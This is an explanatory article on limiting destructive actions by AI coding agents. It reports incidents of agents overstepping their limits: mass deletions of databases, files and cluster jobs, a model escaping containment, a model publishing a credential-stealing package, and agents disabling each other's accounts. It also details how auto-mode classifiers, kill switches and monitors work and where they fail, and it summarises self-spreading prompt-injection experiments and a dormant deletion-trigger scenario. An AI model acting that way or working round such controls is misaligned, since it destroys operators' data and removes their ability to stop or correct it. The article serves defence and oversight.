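The measured catch rate may not hold for the shop. It comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 91%, which means 0.2 to 0.5 errors a year. The cases also come from software developers at one company, and an agent that repairs databases may go wrong in other ways. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside stress test with deliberately ambiguous permissions, in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked. At that rate the shop would expect 1.5 errors a year. The stress test was built to be hard, so the shop's miss rate probably lies between the two results, and its engineers can measure it by running recorded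 sessions with known mistakes through the classifier.

The 80 false blocks do little harm as long as they go back to the agent, which usually needs just one more try. If an engineer had to review them, fatigue would return. Each year the engineer would see about 29,000 false blocks and only one or two that stopped a destructive error, or about 19,000 false blocks for each correct one.

The first stage of the classifier alone is stricter, missing only 6.6% of the 52 actions but blocking 8.5% of harmless calls, which would be 1,700 a day at the shop. A shop that built its own check could use the strict setting for the few commands that delete something and the lenient one for everything else.

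In the study with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the dangerous commands and allowed 116. The testers refused only six of those 116. At their overall refusal rate, they would have refused about 16, so the commands that the classifier missed were also harder for people to spot. Adding a tired approver after auto mode would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

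There is also some evidence from real use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic counts harm as serious if it is at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Users chose their own mode, though, and people who approve by hand may do so because their work is riskier.

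All of these comparisons are between auto mode and people who click through prompts. Anthropic, which sells auto mode, doesn't claim the product beats a careful reviewer, and still tells users to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production.

### The Kiro outage

Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, also asks for permission by default. In December 2025 it was involved in an outage of Cost Explorer, the service AWS customers use to track their spending. Accounts differ on the cause.

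Citing four people familiar with the matter, the Financial Times first reported in *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026) that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes. The agent determined that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. According to Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims*, a senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let AI resolve an issue "without intervention" in at least two outages, which the employee called "small but entirely foreseeable".

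In its published reply, Amazon attributes the outage to user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and not to AI. It says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. According to Amazon, the interruption was brief, affected one service in one of 39 regions, and prompted no customer enquiries. Amazon also calls the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". It had earlier told the Financial Times, according to the news site The Decoder, that the second incident didn't affect a "customer facing AWS service", so there may have been an internal one.

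In its reply, Amazon disputes the cause more than the events. It doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment, but it told the Financial Times that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence. A role with too many permissions explains why the deletion was possible, but not the decision to delete. An engineer working by hand would probably have tried something smaller first. Amazon has a product to protect and the newspaper relied on unnamed insiders, so neither account settles how much of the blame belongs to the agent.

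Amazon also said that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Neither side has said whether the engineer approved the deletion or had turned off Kiro's requests for authorisation. A second person could have objected in either case, and Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

A similar dispute followed in Amazon's retail business in March 2026. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that a briefing note on recent outages listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the contributing factors, and that Amazon planned to have senior engineers approve such changes. CNBC reported that someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting about the outages. Fortune quotes Amazon as saying that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI didn't cause it.

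### Which deletions need a second person

Under two-person approval, an action runs only after someone who didn't request it has agreed. The second person's attention is limited, and requiring approval for all AI-assisted changes would use it up quickly at a company where AI writes much of the code. Senior engineers would end up approving requests without reviewing them carefully, like everyone else. It makes more sense to require approval based on how serious an action's consequences could be.

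Anthropic's review of flagged sessions used a scale that could serve as a starting point. A score of 0 means a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. Deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and company-wide, irreversible harm scores 10. The invented shop could divide its requests like this:

| Request | Who has to agree |
|---|---|
| Search logs or read orders | Nobody |
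| Change one order through the approved function | The classifier |
| Move a table to `trash` for 30 days | One engineer |
| Purge a table from `trash` early | Two engineers |
| Delete a backup or switch off deletion protection | Two engineers |
| Give the agent new permissions | Two engineers |

The action in the last row doesn't delete anything itself, but it can make every later deletion possible. Moving a table to `trash` needs only one engineer because anyone with the right role can move it back. If the shop has three requests a week that need two people, and the second engineer spends ten minutes on each, the rule adds half an hour of work a week.

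A second person also helps when the agent, which can't drop `orders` itself, wrongly asks an engineer to do it. If each engineer misses such a mistake one time in five, two engineers who check independently will both miss it one time in 25. If both rely on the same log line, the risk stays near one in five. The second engineer should therefore read the dry-run report, which comes from the database, before reading the ticket.

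Two-person approval is slow at night, when the second engineer may be asleep. But emergencies rarely require deletion. If a disk fills up, the shop can enlarge it in minutes and wait until morning to decide whether to delete old tables.

The system that runs the command, not the agent, has to enforce the approval rule. An engineer can test this on a copy of the database by trying to approve their own request, approve a request with the agent's credential, and run a command that was changed by one character after two people approved it. The system should refuse all three.

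### Stopping an agent that has started

If a wrong command gets past every approval, someone can still try to stop the agent. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for stopping models in the company's research infrastructure. It halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The Chinese news site behind 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains the steps:

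1. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model at work. If it finds a problem, it raises an alert or pauses the job, depending on the risk.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room.
3. When the job next asks for model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache that briefly stores recent permissions. OpenAI is working to shorten the delay. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software rejects all requests until Control Room works again.

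PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. Even an instant version of this system wouldn't have saved it, because the agent had already sent its single request to Railway, and refusing the model's next request doesn't cancel it. Halting an agent only prevents later deletions.

The 35 seconds also start only once someone or something decides to stop the job. In a September 2026 incident that didn't involve deletion, OpenAI's monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop didn't happen, and someone stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after that, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

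| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| The PocketOS agent deletes a volume | 9 seconds |
| Claude Code's script deletes 55,550 files through folder links | 103 seconds |
| Control Room halts a job after the decision | Up to 35 seconds |
| OpenAI's monitor raises the September alert | Within 15 minutes |
| A person acknowledges the alert | 3 more minutes |
| Someone stops the run by hand | About 2.5 more hours |

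If the agent deletes r rows a minute, the loss before it stops is

r × (time to detect + time to decide + time to halt).

The shop caps deletions at 1,000 rows a minute. If it takes one minute to detect the problem, three to decide and 35 seconds to halt, the shop loses about 4,600 rows. Without a cap, one `DROP TABLE` removes all 40 million within the first minute. Engineers therefore limit the loss more by slowing deletions down than by making the halt a few seconds faster.

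The decision to stop a session is the easiest part to automate. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced stricter monitoring of the company's models. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI halts the process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. An unanswered alert therefore stops the process, which matters most at night. Thirty minutes is far too long for a deletion, but the shop could use the same rule with a limit of one minute, or pause the session first and ask afterwards. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers.

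Stopping an agent also means stopping the processes it has started and closing its database connections. The script that followed folder links ran on its own once the agent had started it, so it would have kept deleting files even if the model had been cut off. If someone had killed the script after 35 seconds, about 36,700 of the 55,550 files would have survived, assuming a steady pace. The shop's stop procedure should block the model's next request, kill the processes on the agent's machine, disable its database role and close its open connections. In PostgreSQL, closing a connection in the middle of a long `DELETE` cancels the whole command and every row survives, but `DROP TABLE` usually finishes too quickly to be cancelled this way.

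An engineer can measure how long a stop takes by starting a harmless session that writes the time into a test table every second, ordering it to stop, and comparing the last entry with the time of the order. The engineer can also switch off the control system while a session is running. If the session continues, the shop would have no way to stop its agent during an outage of the control system.

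### Review after the deletion

Companies also review sessions after they end. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes how the company reviews its own staff's use of Claude. One model flags suspicious exchanges, a second stage filters and summarises them, and researchers then read about 50 sessions a week.

In two incidents, Claude Mythos Preview inadvertently mass-deleted jobs on a cluster of computers shared by many people. The system's first stage flagged both incidents, but the second stage passed neither on to the researchers, probably because it concentrates on more serious risks, such as a model undermining safety research. Anthropic writes that it would have liked the system to pass on such clear violations of users' intentions.

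Faster reporting couldn't have prevented the deletions, because the jobs were already gone when the flags appeared. It could have helped the owners restart their work sooner and led someone to the cause before it happened again. Anthropic describes this kind of after-the-fact review as a defence against "threats that we can recover from". In another case at Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (small groups of programs on a cluster) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran, so nobody had to recover anything.

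A review comes in time only if the damage can still be undone. Suppose the shop reviews its agent's sessions every Monday, and its cloud provider keeps deleted disks for 48 hours. If deletions are equally likely at any time of the week, the shop will discover only two in seven (29%) while the disk still exists. If deleted tables stay in `trash` for 30 days, a weekly review is early enough to recover all of them. A review can't undo sending a customer's address to a stranger, but it lets the shop warn the customer.

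The two cluster incidents are also a reason to keep deletion alarms out of a general queue of suspicious behaviour, where they would sit among alerts that look more serious. At the shop, the database itself can message the on-call engineer whenever any role drops a table or deletes more than 1,000 rows. These messages should be rare enough that the engineer reads each one. To test the alarm, someone can drop a test table on a Friday evening without telling the on-call engineer, and measure how long the engineer takes to ask about it.

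## Keeping backups the agent cannot reach

If the agent purges a table from `trash`, or deletes something that soft delete doesn't cover, the shop's engineers can restore it only from a backup. An agent that can delete the data may also be able to delete the backup, so the engineers should plan for a session that does both.

### Replicas, snapshots and backups

A replica can take over within minutes if the main database server breaks down. But it also copies every change, including `DROP TABLE orders`, usually within a second or so.

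A snapshot records the state of a disk at one moment. Later changes to the database don't affect it, and engineers can restore it quickly. But providers sometimes store the snapshot with the disk, as Railway did for PocketOS, so deleting the disk also deletes the snapshot.

A backup is a copy of a system's past state, stored apart from that system. The more separate the two actually are, the more protection the backup provides.

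PostgreSQL can make a replica wait before applying changes. If the shop set a one-hour delay, an engineer who noticed the dropped table within that hour could pause the replica and still find `orders` in it. Recovering the table this way would be much faster than copying 2 terabytes back from storage. After an hour the replica drops the table too, so the delay only helps if an alarm goes off and someone responds before then.

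### The law professor's notes

On 4 November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. Claude deleted the final syllabus for the current term and Baude's constitutional law notes from 2023. According to Al Watan's *Claude يحذف منهج أستاذ جامعي* (2026), Claude had found one wrong page reference but hadn't made the edits. PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły* (2026) quotes the message Baude found after lunch, in which Claude wrote that the files could not be restored. Claude also suggested trying Dropbox, a service that syncs files between devices, and Baude recovered everything from there.

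A sync service repeats deletions just as a replica does, so syncing alone would not have saved the notes. Dropbox also keeps earlier versions and deleted files. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, attributes the recovery to this history being outside Claude's reach. That explanation fits the outcome, but Cross adds that nobody has disclosed which model or interface Baude used. An agent controlling a browser signed in to Dropbox might have been able to purge the history too.

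Such a history usually expires, as a soft delete does, and someone whose three-year-old notes were deleted without any message might not notice in time. VPNOverview's *Ransomware Attackers Compromise Backups to Ensure Ransom Payment* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns against using sync services as the only backup.

### Credentials, accounts and locks

The invented shop's engineers have put the administrator's key out of the agent's reach, but the agent may someday find another administrator's key. The backups should survive even if it does.

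No credential stored in production should be able to delete or overwrite a backup. A program in a separate backup account can log in to the database with a read-only role and fetch the copy, so that production holds no key to the backups. But the backup account can then read every customer's data, so it needs as much protection as production. If production uploads the copies instead, its key should only allow it to add new files.

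The backup account also needs its own administrators. If a production administrator can grant themselves access to it, so can an agent with that administrator's credentials. The decryption key needs the same separation, because an agent that deletes the only copy makes every backup useless.

Backup administrators can lose their keys too, so the backups themselves need a lock. An immutable backup cannot be changed or deleted by anyone, including its owner, before a set date. NCSC's *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups* suggests blocking every request to delete or alter a backup once it exists. The advice is about criminals who destroy backups before demanding a ransom, but the lock works the same way against an agent. Some storage services also offer a weaker lock that an administrator with a special permission can lift. This lock prevents mistakes but does not stop an agent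 that has that administrator's key.

A strict lock prevents the shop from deleting backups early, whether to save money or to remove data it should never have stored. If the shop keeps 30 daily and 12 monthly copies of 2 terabytes each, it stores 84 terabytes. At an invented price of $20 per terabyte a month, this costs $1,680 a month.

The monthly copies protect against damage that people notice late. If the agent deletes a table of old tax records in March and an accountant looks for it in May, all 30 daily copies were made after the deletion.

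An agent can also prevent future recovery by stopping the backup job or shortening the retention period for new copies. The old copies then expire on schedule and no lasting copies replace them. Westcoast Cloud's *5 Principles of Ransomware Resistant Cloud Backup* (2025) reproduces the NCSC's advice that a backup service should raise an alert when someone requests mass deletions, stops backups or changes retention periods, whether or not the attempt succeeds. The advice also says the service should offer several ways of delivering alerts, in case the customer's own systems are compromised.

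An engineer can test the lock by logging in as the backup account's most powerful administrator and trying to delete a small locked test file, overwrite it and move its expiry date earlier. All three attempts should fail, and each should raise an alert.

The NCSC's rules for backups, listed in NHS Digital's *Backups and Office 365 guidance*, also include a check that at least one backup is offline at any given time. An agent cannot use any credential to erase a disk in a locked cupboard, but if someone at the shop swaps that disk once a week, it may be missing up to a million orders.

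### The UniSuper deletion

A lock limits what the customer can delete, but the provider can still delete data by mistake. In May 2024, Google Cloud deleted a private cloud (a group of machines reserved for one customer) belonging to UniSuper, one of Australia's largest pension funds. No AI agent was involved. Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) explains that Google's staff had left one field blank when they set up the private cloud with an internal tool in early 2023, so the tool scheduled it for automatic deletion after one year. UniSuper got no warning because Google sends one only when the customer has requested the deletion.

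The private cloud spanned two zones, which are separate parts of a Google region, but this didn't help because the deletion covered the whole private cloud. The companies' accounts of what helped differ in emphasis. In a joint statement with Google on 8 May, UniSuper (2024) credited backups at another provider with minimising data loss and significantly improving the restoration. Google's review, published 16 days later, adds that backups in Google's own storage service in the same region also survived, and calls these and third-party backup software "instrumental" in the rapid restoration.

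Neither account gives the share of the data that came from each copy. The case is good evidence for keeping a copy outside anything that a single operation can delete, but weaker evidence that the copy must be with another company. UniSuper does credit its multi-cloud strategy with enabling the recovery, in *What we have learned from our systems outage* (2025).

At the invented shop, different copies of `orders` would fare as follows:

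| Copy | The agent drops `orders` | The agent finds an administrator's key and deletes everything in the production account | The provider deletes all of the shop's accounts | The agent drops a rarely used table and staff notice after 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live replica | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Daily snapshots on the same disk, kept for a week | Safe | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Daily backups in the production account, kept for 30 days | Safe | Lost | Lost | Safe |
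| Locked backups in a separate account, kept for 30 days | Safe | Safe | Lost | Safe |
| Locked backups at another provider, kept for 30 days | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |

### Recovery point and recovery time

Engineers describe a restoration with two measures. The recovery point is the latest moment to which they can restore the data, so it determines how much recent data they lose. The recovery time is how long it takes from the loss until the service works again. If the shop takes λ orders an hour, its newest usable copy is a hours old and the restoration takes T hours, then

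orders lost from the database = λ × a,

orders missed during the outage = λ × T.

With a daily backup, a can reach 24 hours, so the shop loses up to

6,000 × 24 = 144,000 orders.

The true maximum is a little higher if each backup takes 2.8 hours and captures the database as it was when the backup started. Just before a new backup finishes, the newest usable one is 26.8 hours old and lacks about 161,000 orders.

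PostgreSQL records every change in a log, and the shop can copy this log to the backup account every five minutes. It would then lose at most 500 orders. To restore the database, engineers load the last full backup and replay the log. They have to stop the replay just before the agent's `DROP TABLE orders` command, which is also in the log and would delete the table again.

Loading the full backup at 200 megabytes a second takes

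2,000,000 MB ÷ 200 MB/s = 10,000 seconds ≈ 2.8 hours,

before any checks. During that time the shop misses about 16,700 orders, more than 30 times the 500 it loses from the database. Once it copies the log every five minutes, it therefore gains more from restoring faster than from copying more often. Replaying the log takes time too. If PostgreSQL replays it ten times as fast as the shop wrote it (an invented speed), a full day's log adds 2.4 hours. With a full backup every six hours, the replay would take at most 36 minutes.

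UniSuper's outage lasted far longer than such a calculation would suggest. Its online services were down for nine days, according to iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup*, although it had good copies of its data. The teams also had to restore the private cloud, its network and security settings, and the applications. When members could log in again on 13 May, UniSuper's *Outage update* (2024) warned that their balances might not include transactions UniSuper hadn't processed yet. The shop's estimate of 2.8 hours covers only restoring the database. If the agent deletes the servers too, the engineers need a separate copy of everything needed to rebuild them.

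### Backups that failed when someone needed them

In January 2017, the code-hosting company GitLab had several backup methods, and almost none of them worked. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes how an engineer accidentally deleted production data. A surge in load had stopped the replica database from keeping up with the main one. Because GitLab didn't archive its database log, its engineers had to empty the replica and copy everything again. The copying seemed to hang, so one engineer tried to empty the replica's data folder once more, but ran the command on the main server. By the time the engineer stopped it, about 300 gigabytes were gone.

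A working replica would probably have saved GitLab. PostgreSQL passes on changes to the database, such as a dropped table, but not the deletion of files on the main server's disk. The engineers had just emptied the replica, though, so they looked for other copies:

- Daily exports: the storage folder was empty. The export program was made for PostgreSQL 9.2 and the database ran on 9.6, so every export had ended in an error. The server had sent error messages by email, but the receiving mail server rejected them because they lacked the required authentication.
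- Cloud disk snapshots: GitLab used these for other servers but had never turned them on for its databases, because it assumed the other methods were enough.
- A daily snapshot for staging: this worked, but it was almost 24 hours old.
- A manual snapshot: an engineer had happened to make one about six hours earlier to have fresh data for a test.

GitLab used the manual snapshot, which took around 18 hours to copy back because staging's cheap disks transferred only about 60 megabits a second. At that speed, the invented shop would need three days to copy its 2 terabytes. GitLab permanently lost about six hours of changes, which it estimates affected 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. It had not tested its backups regularly because nobody was responsible for doing so.

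In October 2026, about a month before the premiere, the Swedish broadcaster TV4 lost a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* because a backup failed. The newspaper Aftonbladet first reported the loss, and Örn (2026) summarises its report in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*. Aftonbladet's sources said that the production company had given an AI agent access to the server and that the agent had deleted the edited season, which had taken hundreds of days of work. TV4 confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it knew nothing about an AI agent.

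Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports that TV4 then investigated and found that human error had caused the deletion, with no AI involved. The broadcaster's investigation is probably better evidence than unnamed sources, although TV4 was examining a failure in one of its own shows. The incident is therefore not a confirmed deletion by an agent. A working backup would have saved the edit whether a person or an agent deleted it.

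The raw footage survived, so editors could cut the season again, and TV4 postponed the launch to 2027. The shop's equivalent of the raw footage is its payment provider's records and its confirmation emails. PocketOS's founder rebuilt bookings by hand from such sources, but the shop would have up to 144,000 orders to rebuild.

### How to run a restore test

An engineer has to restore a backup to find out whether it works. James L (2019), in *Offline backups in an online world*, written for the NCSC, advises companies to test their backups regularly. A monthly test at the invented shop could go like this:

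1. On a day that nobody has announced, an engineer who didn't set up the backups is told to restore the database as it is at that moment. A colleague starts a clock.
2. The engineer creates an empty server in a separate account. They may use only written instructions and credentials that would survive the loss of the production account.
3. They block the server's outgoing connections. GitLab removed webhooks, which are automatic messages to other systems, from its staging copies for the same reason. A restored shop might otherwise email customers or charge their cards again.
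4. They load the last full backup and replay the log.
5. They check the data, connect a copy of the shop's software and place a test order. The colleague stops the clock.
6. They delete the test copy, since it contains customers' data.

The shop should decide beforehand what counts as passing. It could require all of the following:

- The newest order in the copy is at most five minutes older than the start of the test.
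- The test order goes through within six hours. This allows 2.8 hours for loading, up to 2.4 for the log and the rest for checks.
- For each day, the number of orders and the total paid match the payment provider's records.
- The engineer needed no help and no credential from production.

The shop needs to compare both a random sample of rows and the daily totals. If 1,000 random orders are correct, the 3/n rule still allows errors in up to 0.3% of the table, or 120,000 orders. The daily totals cover every order but don't reveal a wrong address. A few times a year, the engineer should also restore one of the oldest monthly copies, because a file that nobody has opened for a year may need software the shop no longer runs.

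Between tests, the backup account can check the age of its newest copy and raise an alarm if that copy is more than ten minutes old. This would catch a failure like GitLab's, where the backup job reported errors only by email, and the email never arrived. GitLab's plan after the outage included automated restore tests, hourly snapshots and an owner for data durability.

Before a real restoration begins, someone also has to stop the agent and find out what misled it. If the false log line about the migration is still there when the agent restarts, the agent may drop the restored table.

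The engineers also have to keep new orders from reusing the numbers of lost ones, because customers still have confirmations with those numbers. GitLab solved this by increasing all its ID counters by 100,000. If the shop lost a full day of orders, it would need a larger increase, since 144,000 order numbers could already be in use.

### Damage that a backup does not repair

Restoring a database doesn't bring back the 16,700 orders that customers couldn't place during the outage, and it can't undo a leak if the agent has sent customers' addresses to a stranger. Backups also increase the risk of a leak, because each one is another full copy of the data.

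Slow corruption is harder to recover from, because the backup system copies the wrong values too. Suppose a false note in the agent's memory leads it to enter the wrong postcode in 50 orders a day, and staff notice after 60 days. By then 3,000 orders are wrong, and every daily backup from the past 30 days contains some of the errors. A monthly backup from before the first error has none, but replacing the live database with it would delete at least 60 days of orders, or 8.6 million.

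The engineers should instead load the old copy on a separate server and copy back only the postcodes that the agent changed. They can find the affected rows if the database records which role made each change. This works for orders that are in the old copy. For later orders, the right postcode may exist only in the log copies from before the agent changed it. The shop should therefore keep those log copies, and the full backups needed to replay them, for as long as such an error might go unnoticed.

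## When one bad context becomes many

The damage so far has stayed inside one company, even when the agent also destroys the backups. Anthropic has argued in a series of risk reports that one bad session is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and it has revised its assessment twice this year. That argument is about harms slower than deletion, so it has to be tested before an operator can rely on it.

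### Anthropic's argument in February 2026

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* covers Claude Opus 4.6, mostly as Anthropic's own staff use it. Anthropic uses "catastrophe" to mean something far worse than a lost database. The report considers eight ways a model could sabotage an AI company or a government and make a later disaster more likely, for example by poisoning the training data of future models, but it doesn't count ordinary deletion among them.

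Suppose one instance of the model comes across text that gives it a harmful goal. The argument then has four steps:

1. Access: within a single context window (the text a model can take in at once), the instance very probably lacks the access to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't expect to give the model more security permissions than one employee has.
2. Channels: to do more, the instance has to pass its goal to other sessions. It can push code, send internal messages or ask users to post something, and these are plain-text channels that monitors or employees watch.
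3. Numbers: if a large piece of unusual text reaches hundreds of instances over a few days, at least one person will probably come across it.
4. Time: most paths to catastrophe take at least a few days to become irreversible, so staff could probably stop the spread before then.

The first attempt to pass the goal on to other instances might also fail, or it might make them behave so erratically that someone notices. Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible".

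The third step is strong when the harm needs many sessions. Suppose a monitor checks a random 10% of sessions and recognises every bad one. A plan that needs 300 bad sessions goes unnoticed with probability

0.9^300,

which is less than one in a trillion. In practice a monitor that misjudges a text once will probably misjudge it again, so the real chance is much higher. The plan still has to survive hundreds of opportunities for someone to notice it.

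*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the independent AI model evaluator METR, gives this step some support. METR collected 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and concluded that routine monitoring could catch all of them if companies applied it. METR can't rule out worse incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

Anthropic also says that its automatic monitors didn't cover all internal use, or any use by outside customers, and that it hadn't tested them end to end. The invented shop is an outside customer, so the third step applies there only if the shop's own staff or software read the agent's sessions.

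### The revisions in April and August

In April, Anthropic published a similar assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. Much of the passage on spread is the same, but some of the wording differs:

| Point | February, Claude Opus 4.6 | April, Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Access within one context window | Very unlikely to be enough for a catastrophe | No such sentence |
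| Text that reaches hundreds of instances over a few days | Someone will probably notice, and could probably stop the spread in time | Someone will probably notice, which limits the risk from attacks that take days and from recoverable damage |
| Spread between agents on the open internet | Not discussed | Possible, with less monitoring, but a low risk for this model |
| Mistakes | Includes innocent mistakes when the stakes are high | Excludes "honest mistakes" |
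| Overall risk | Very low but not negligible | Very low, but higher than for previous models |

In the April assessment, Anthropic also writes that Mythos Preview has the opportunity to perform most of the actions the company worries about, so limited access alone can't rule any of them out. Anthropic calls monitoring after the fact unsuitable for irreversible actions.

The April wording is more useful to someone who runs a database because it states the conditions on which the reassurance depends. An agent that drops a table with no backup meets neither condition. The April assessment also excludes honest mistakes, so it probably wouldn't cover an agent that deletes a production system it mistakes for a test system.

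In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blogger's close reading of Anthropic's 186-page report, the company's individual claims still support a "very low" rating, and it chose the higher one because it had become less certain. The August rating also covers newer models, including one that Anthropic uses only internally.

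The blogger doubts that Anthropic would notice a problem as reliably as it assumes. Anthropic had run 141,006 cybersecurity tests in which the models had unintended internet access. The models broke into real systems in three incidents, which Anthropic discovered only through a later review. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of agents.

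In *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, largely agrees with the April analysis but doubts that it will hold for long. Anthropic's case rests partly on Mythos Preview being poor at carrying out long plans unnoticed, and Redwood expects that barrier to disappear soon. Tests before release also can't reveal a trait that a model picks up afterwards. Redwood gives an example of one that spread after release, when xAI's model Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X for a time.

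### The argument applied to deletion

Two of the four steps do not hold for deletion. At PocketOS, a single context had all the access it needed, and nobody had days to respond. The incident was close to a catastrophe for the company, though not in Anthropic's sense of the word.

Numbers offer less protection as well. Suppose every session at the shop reads the same false text. Each session deletes something important with probability p, and someone recognises the problem after a session with probability m. The chance that a deletion comes no later than the first detection is

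p / (p + m − pm).

If p is 1% and m is 10%, this is about 9%. The monitor misses one deletion in eleven because a deletion needs only one session, though it would almost certainly catch a plan that needs 300. If the shop restricts the agent's credentials so that p falls to 0.01%, the chance drops to 0.1%. Monitoring alone can't match that with p still at 1%, even if it catches more than nine bad sessions in ten, because a deletion in the first session happens before any review.

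One compromised context can destroy everything its credentials reach. The damage extends to other companies only if those credentials cover many companies' data or the same fault occurs in many sessions.

### Shared notes and messages

A poisoned memory note affects one agent until several agents share the memory. Then each agent that loads the note may act on it and do damage, and the maximum damage depends on the permissions of the most privileged agent.

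Agents can also copy the text themselves. Matsuoka summarises AgentWorm, an experiment on OpenClaw in an isolated test network. One message led an agent to save planted text in its startup settings, act on it after a restart and pass it to other agents. Across 2,250 trials with five models, the whole chain worked 63% of the time. Blocking the harmful shell command prevented immediate damage, but agents could still carry the text and pass it on. A temporary sandbox, which kept the text out of the permanent settings, stopped the chain completely. The most specific written warning reduced the chain's success rate only from 65% to 37%.

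An earlier experiment, Morris-II, used email assistants that read old messages while writing new ones. The planted text survived 20 steps from one assistant to the next almost always with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 64% of the time with Gemini 1.5 Pro, both now old models. A detector that compared each assistant's input with its output caught all the copies and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless messages.

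Whether such a text spreads or dies out depends on how many further agents each compromised agent affects before someone cleans it up. Matsuoka works through an example with invented numbers for two groups, networked agents and more isolated ones:

| One compromised agent | New networked agents affected | New isolated agents affected |
|---|---|---|
| Networked | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Isolated | 0.55 | 0.45 |

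Within each group the number is below one, so an outbreak confined to that group would die out. Together the groups sustain it, because networked agents infect isolated ones and those infect networked ones in return. With a and d for the numbers within the groups, both below one, and b and c for those between them, an outbreak grows if

bc > (1 − a)(1 − d).

Here 0.22 is greater than 0.1375, and the outbreak grows by about 9% per generation. In a second version, operators isolate messages, quarantine imported text and remove compromised agents faster. Each generation is then 38% as large as the one before.

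An engineer at the shop can use this without knowing the true numbers. If the repair agent's ticket notes go to a customer-service agent, and that agent's summaries go back, the two form a loop. To test for this loop, the engineer can put a harmless marker sentence in one ticket and search both agents' later contexts for it. If the sentence returns to the repair agent, a false statement about a migration could return the same way and look like independent confirmation.

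Agents can damage each other's work without any planted text. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three copies of a model worked on a shared server, each told to translate the same program into a different language. None knew about the others. They soon took the others' changes for deliberate obstruction, disabled each other's accounts and killed each other's processes. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, but most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The shop could create the same conflict by telling one agent to keep disk use below 80% and another to keep every log for a year.

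### Updates and packages

An update reaches many machines without any agent passing it on. The malicious Amazon Q release went out through an official extension, and only a syntax error kept it from running.

An agent can also be the source of a compromise. In one of the three incidents Anthropic found in its review, a model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Anthropic identifies the model as Claude Mythos 5 and calls the incident the most concerning of the three. According to Matsuoka, the package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. On one system, at a security company, it collected credentials that the model then used to gain further access.

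The package stole credentials and deleted nothing. But the case contradicts a simple version of the single-context argument, since one agent's output ran on machines whose owners had no connection to the agent. The agent didn't need access to those machines, because their software fetched and ran the package automatically. A company can reduce this risk by installing only package versions that someone has approved.

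### The same mistake in many places

Many agents can make the same mistake without communicating. Anthropic calls individual agents "low variance", meaning that copies of a model in similar situations tend to act alike, even when they have many options. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started together gave their code branches the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another, agents sharing a job queue all flooded it with requests, up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

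Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, because their contexts differ and they don't all run on Claude. But a widely used tool can still give them the same context. Suppose a popular migration program releases a version that logs "old table no longer in use" before it has finished copying. If 10,000 companies use it and agents at 2% of them drop the old table, 200 companies lose a table on roughly the same day without being attacked. Each company that investigated would find what looks like an isolated error.

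This also weakens any control that relies on a second copy of the same model, because a reviewing agent that reads the same log line will probably be misled by it too.

### What the "Order 66" analysis documents

Matsuoka's analysis combines several of these routes into one scenario. Its name comes from *Star Wars*, where one openly transmitted order makes an army with hidden implants turn on its commanders. In the agent version, thousands of installations contain a dormant rule to delete everything they can reach, and an ordinary-looking email activates it.

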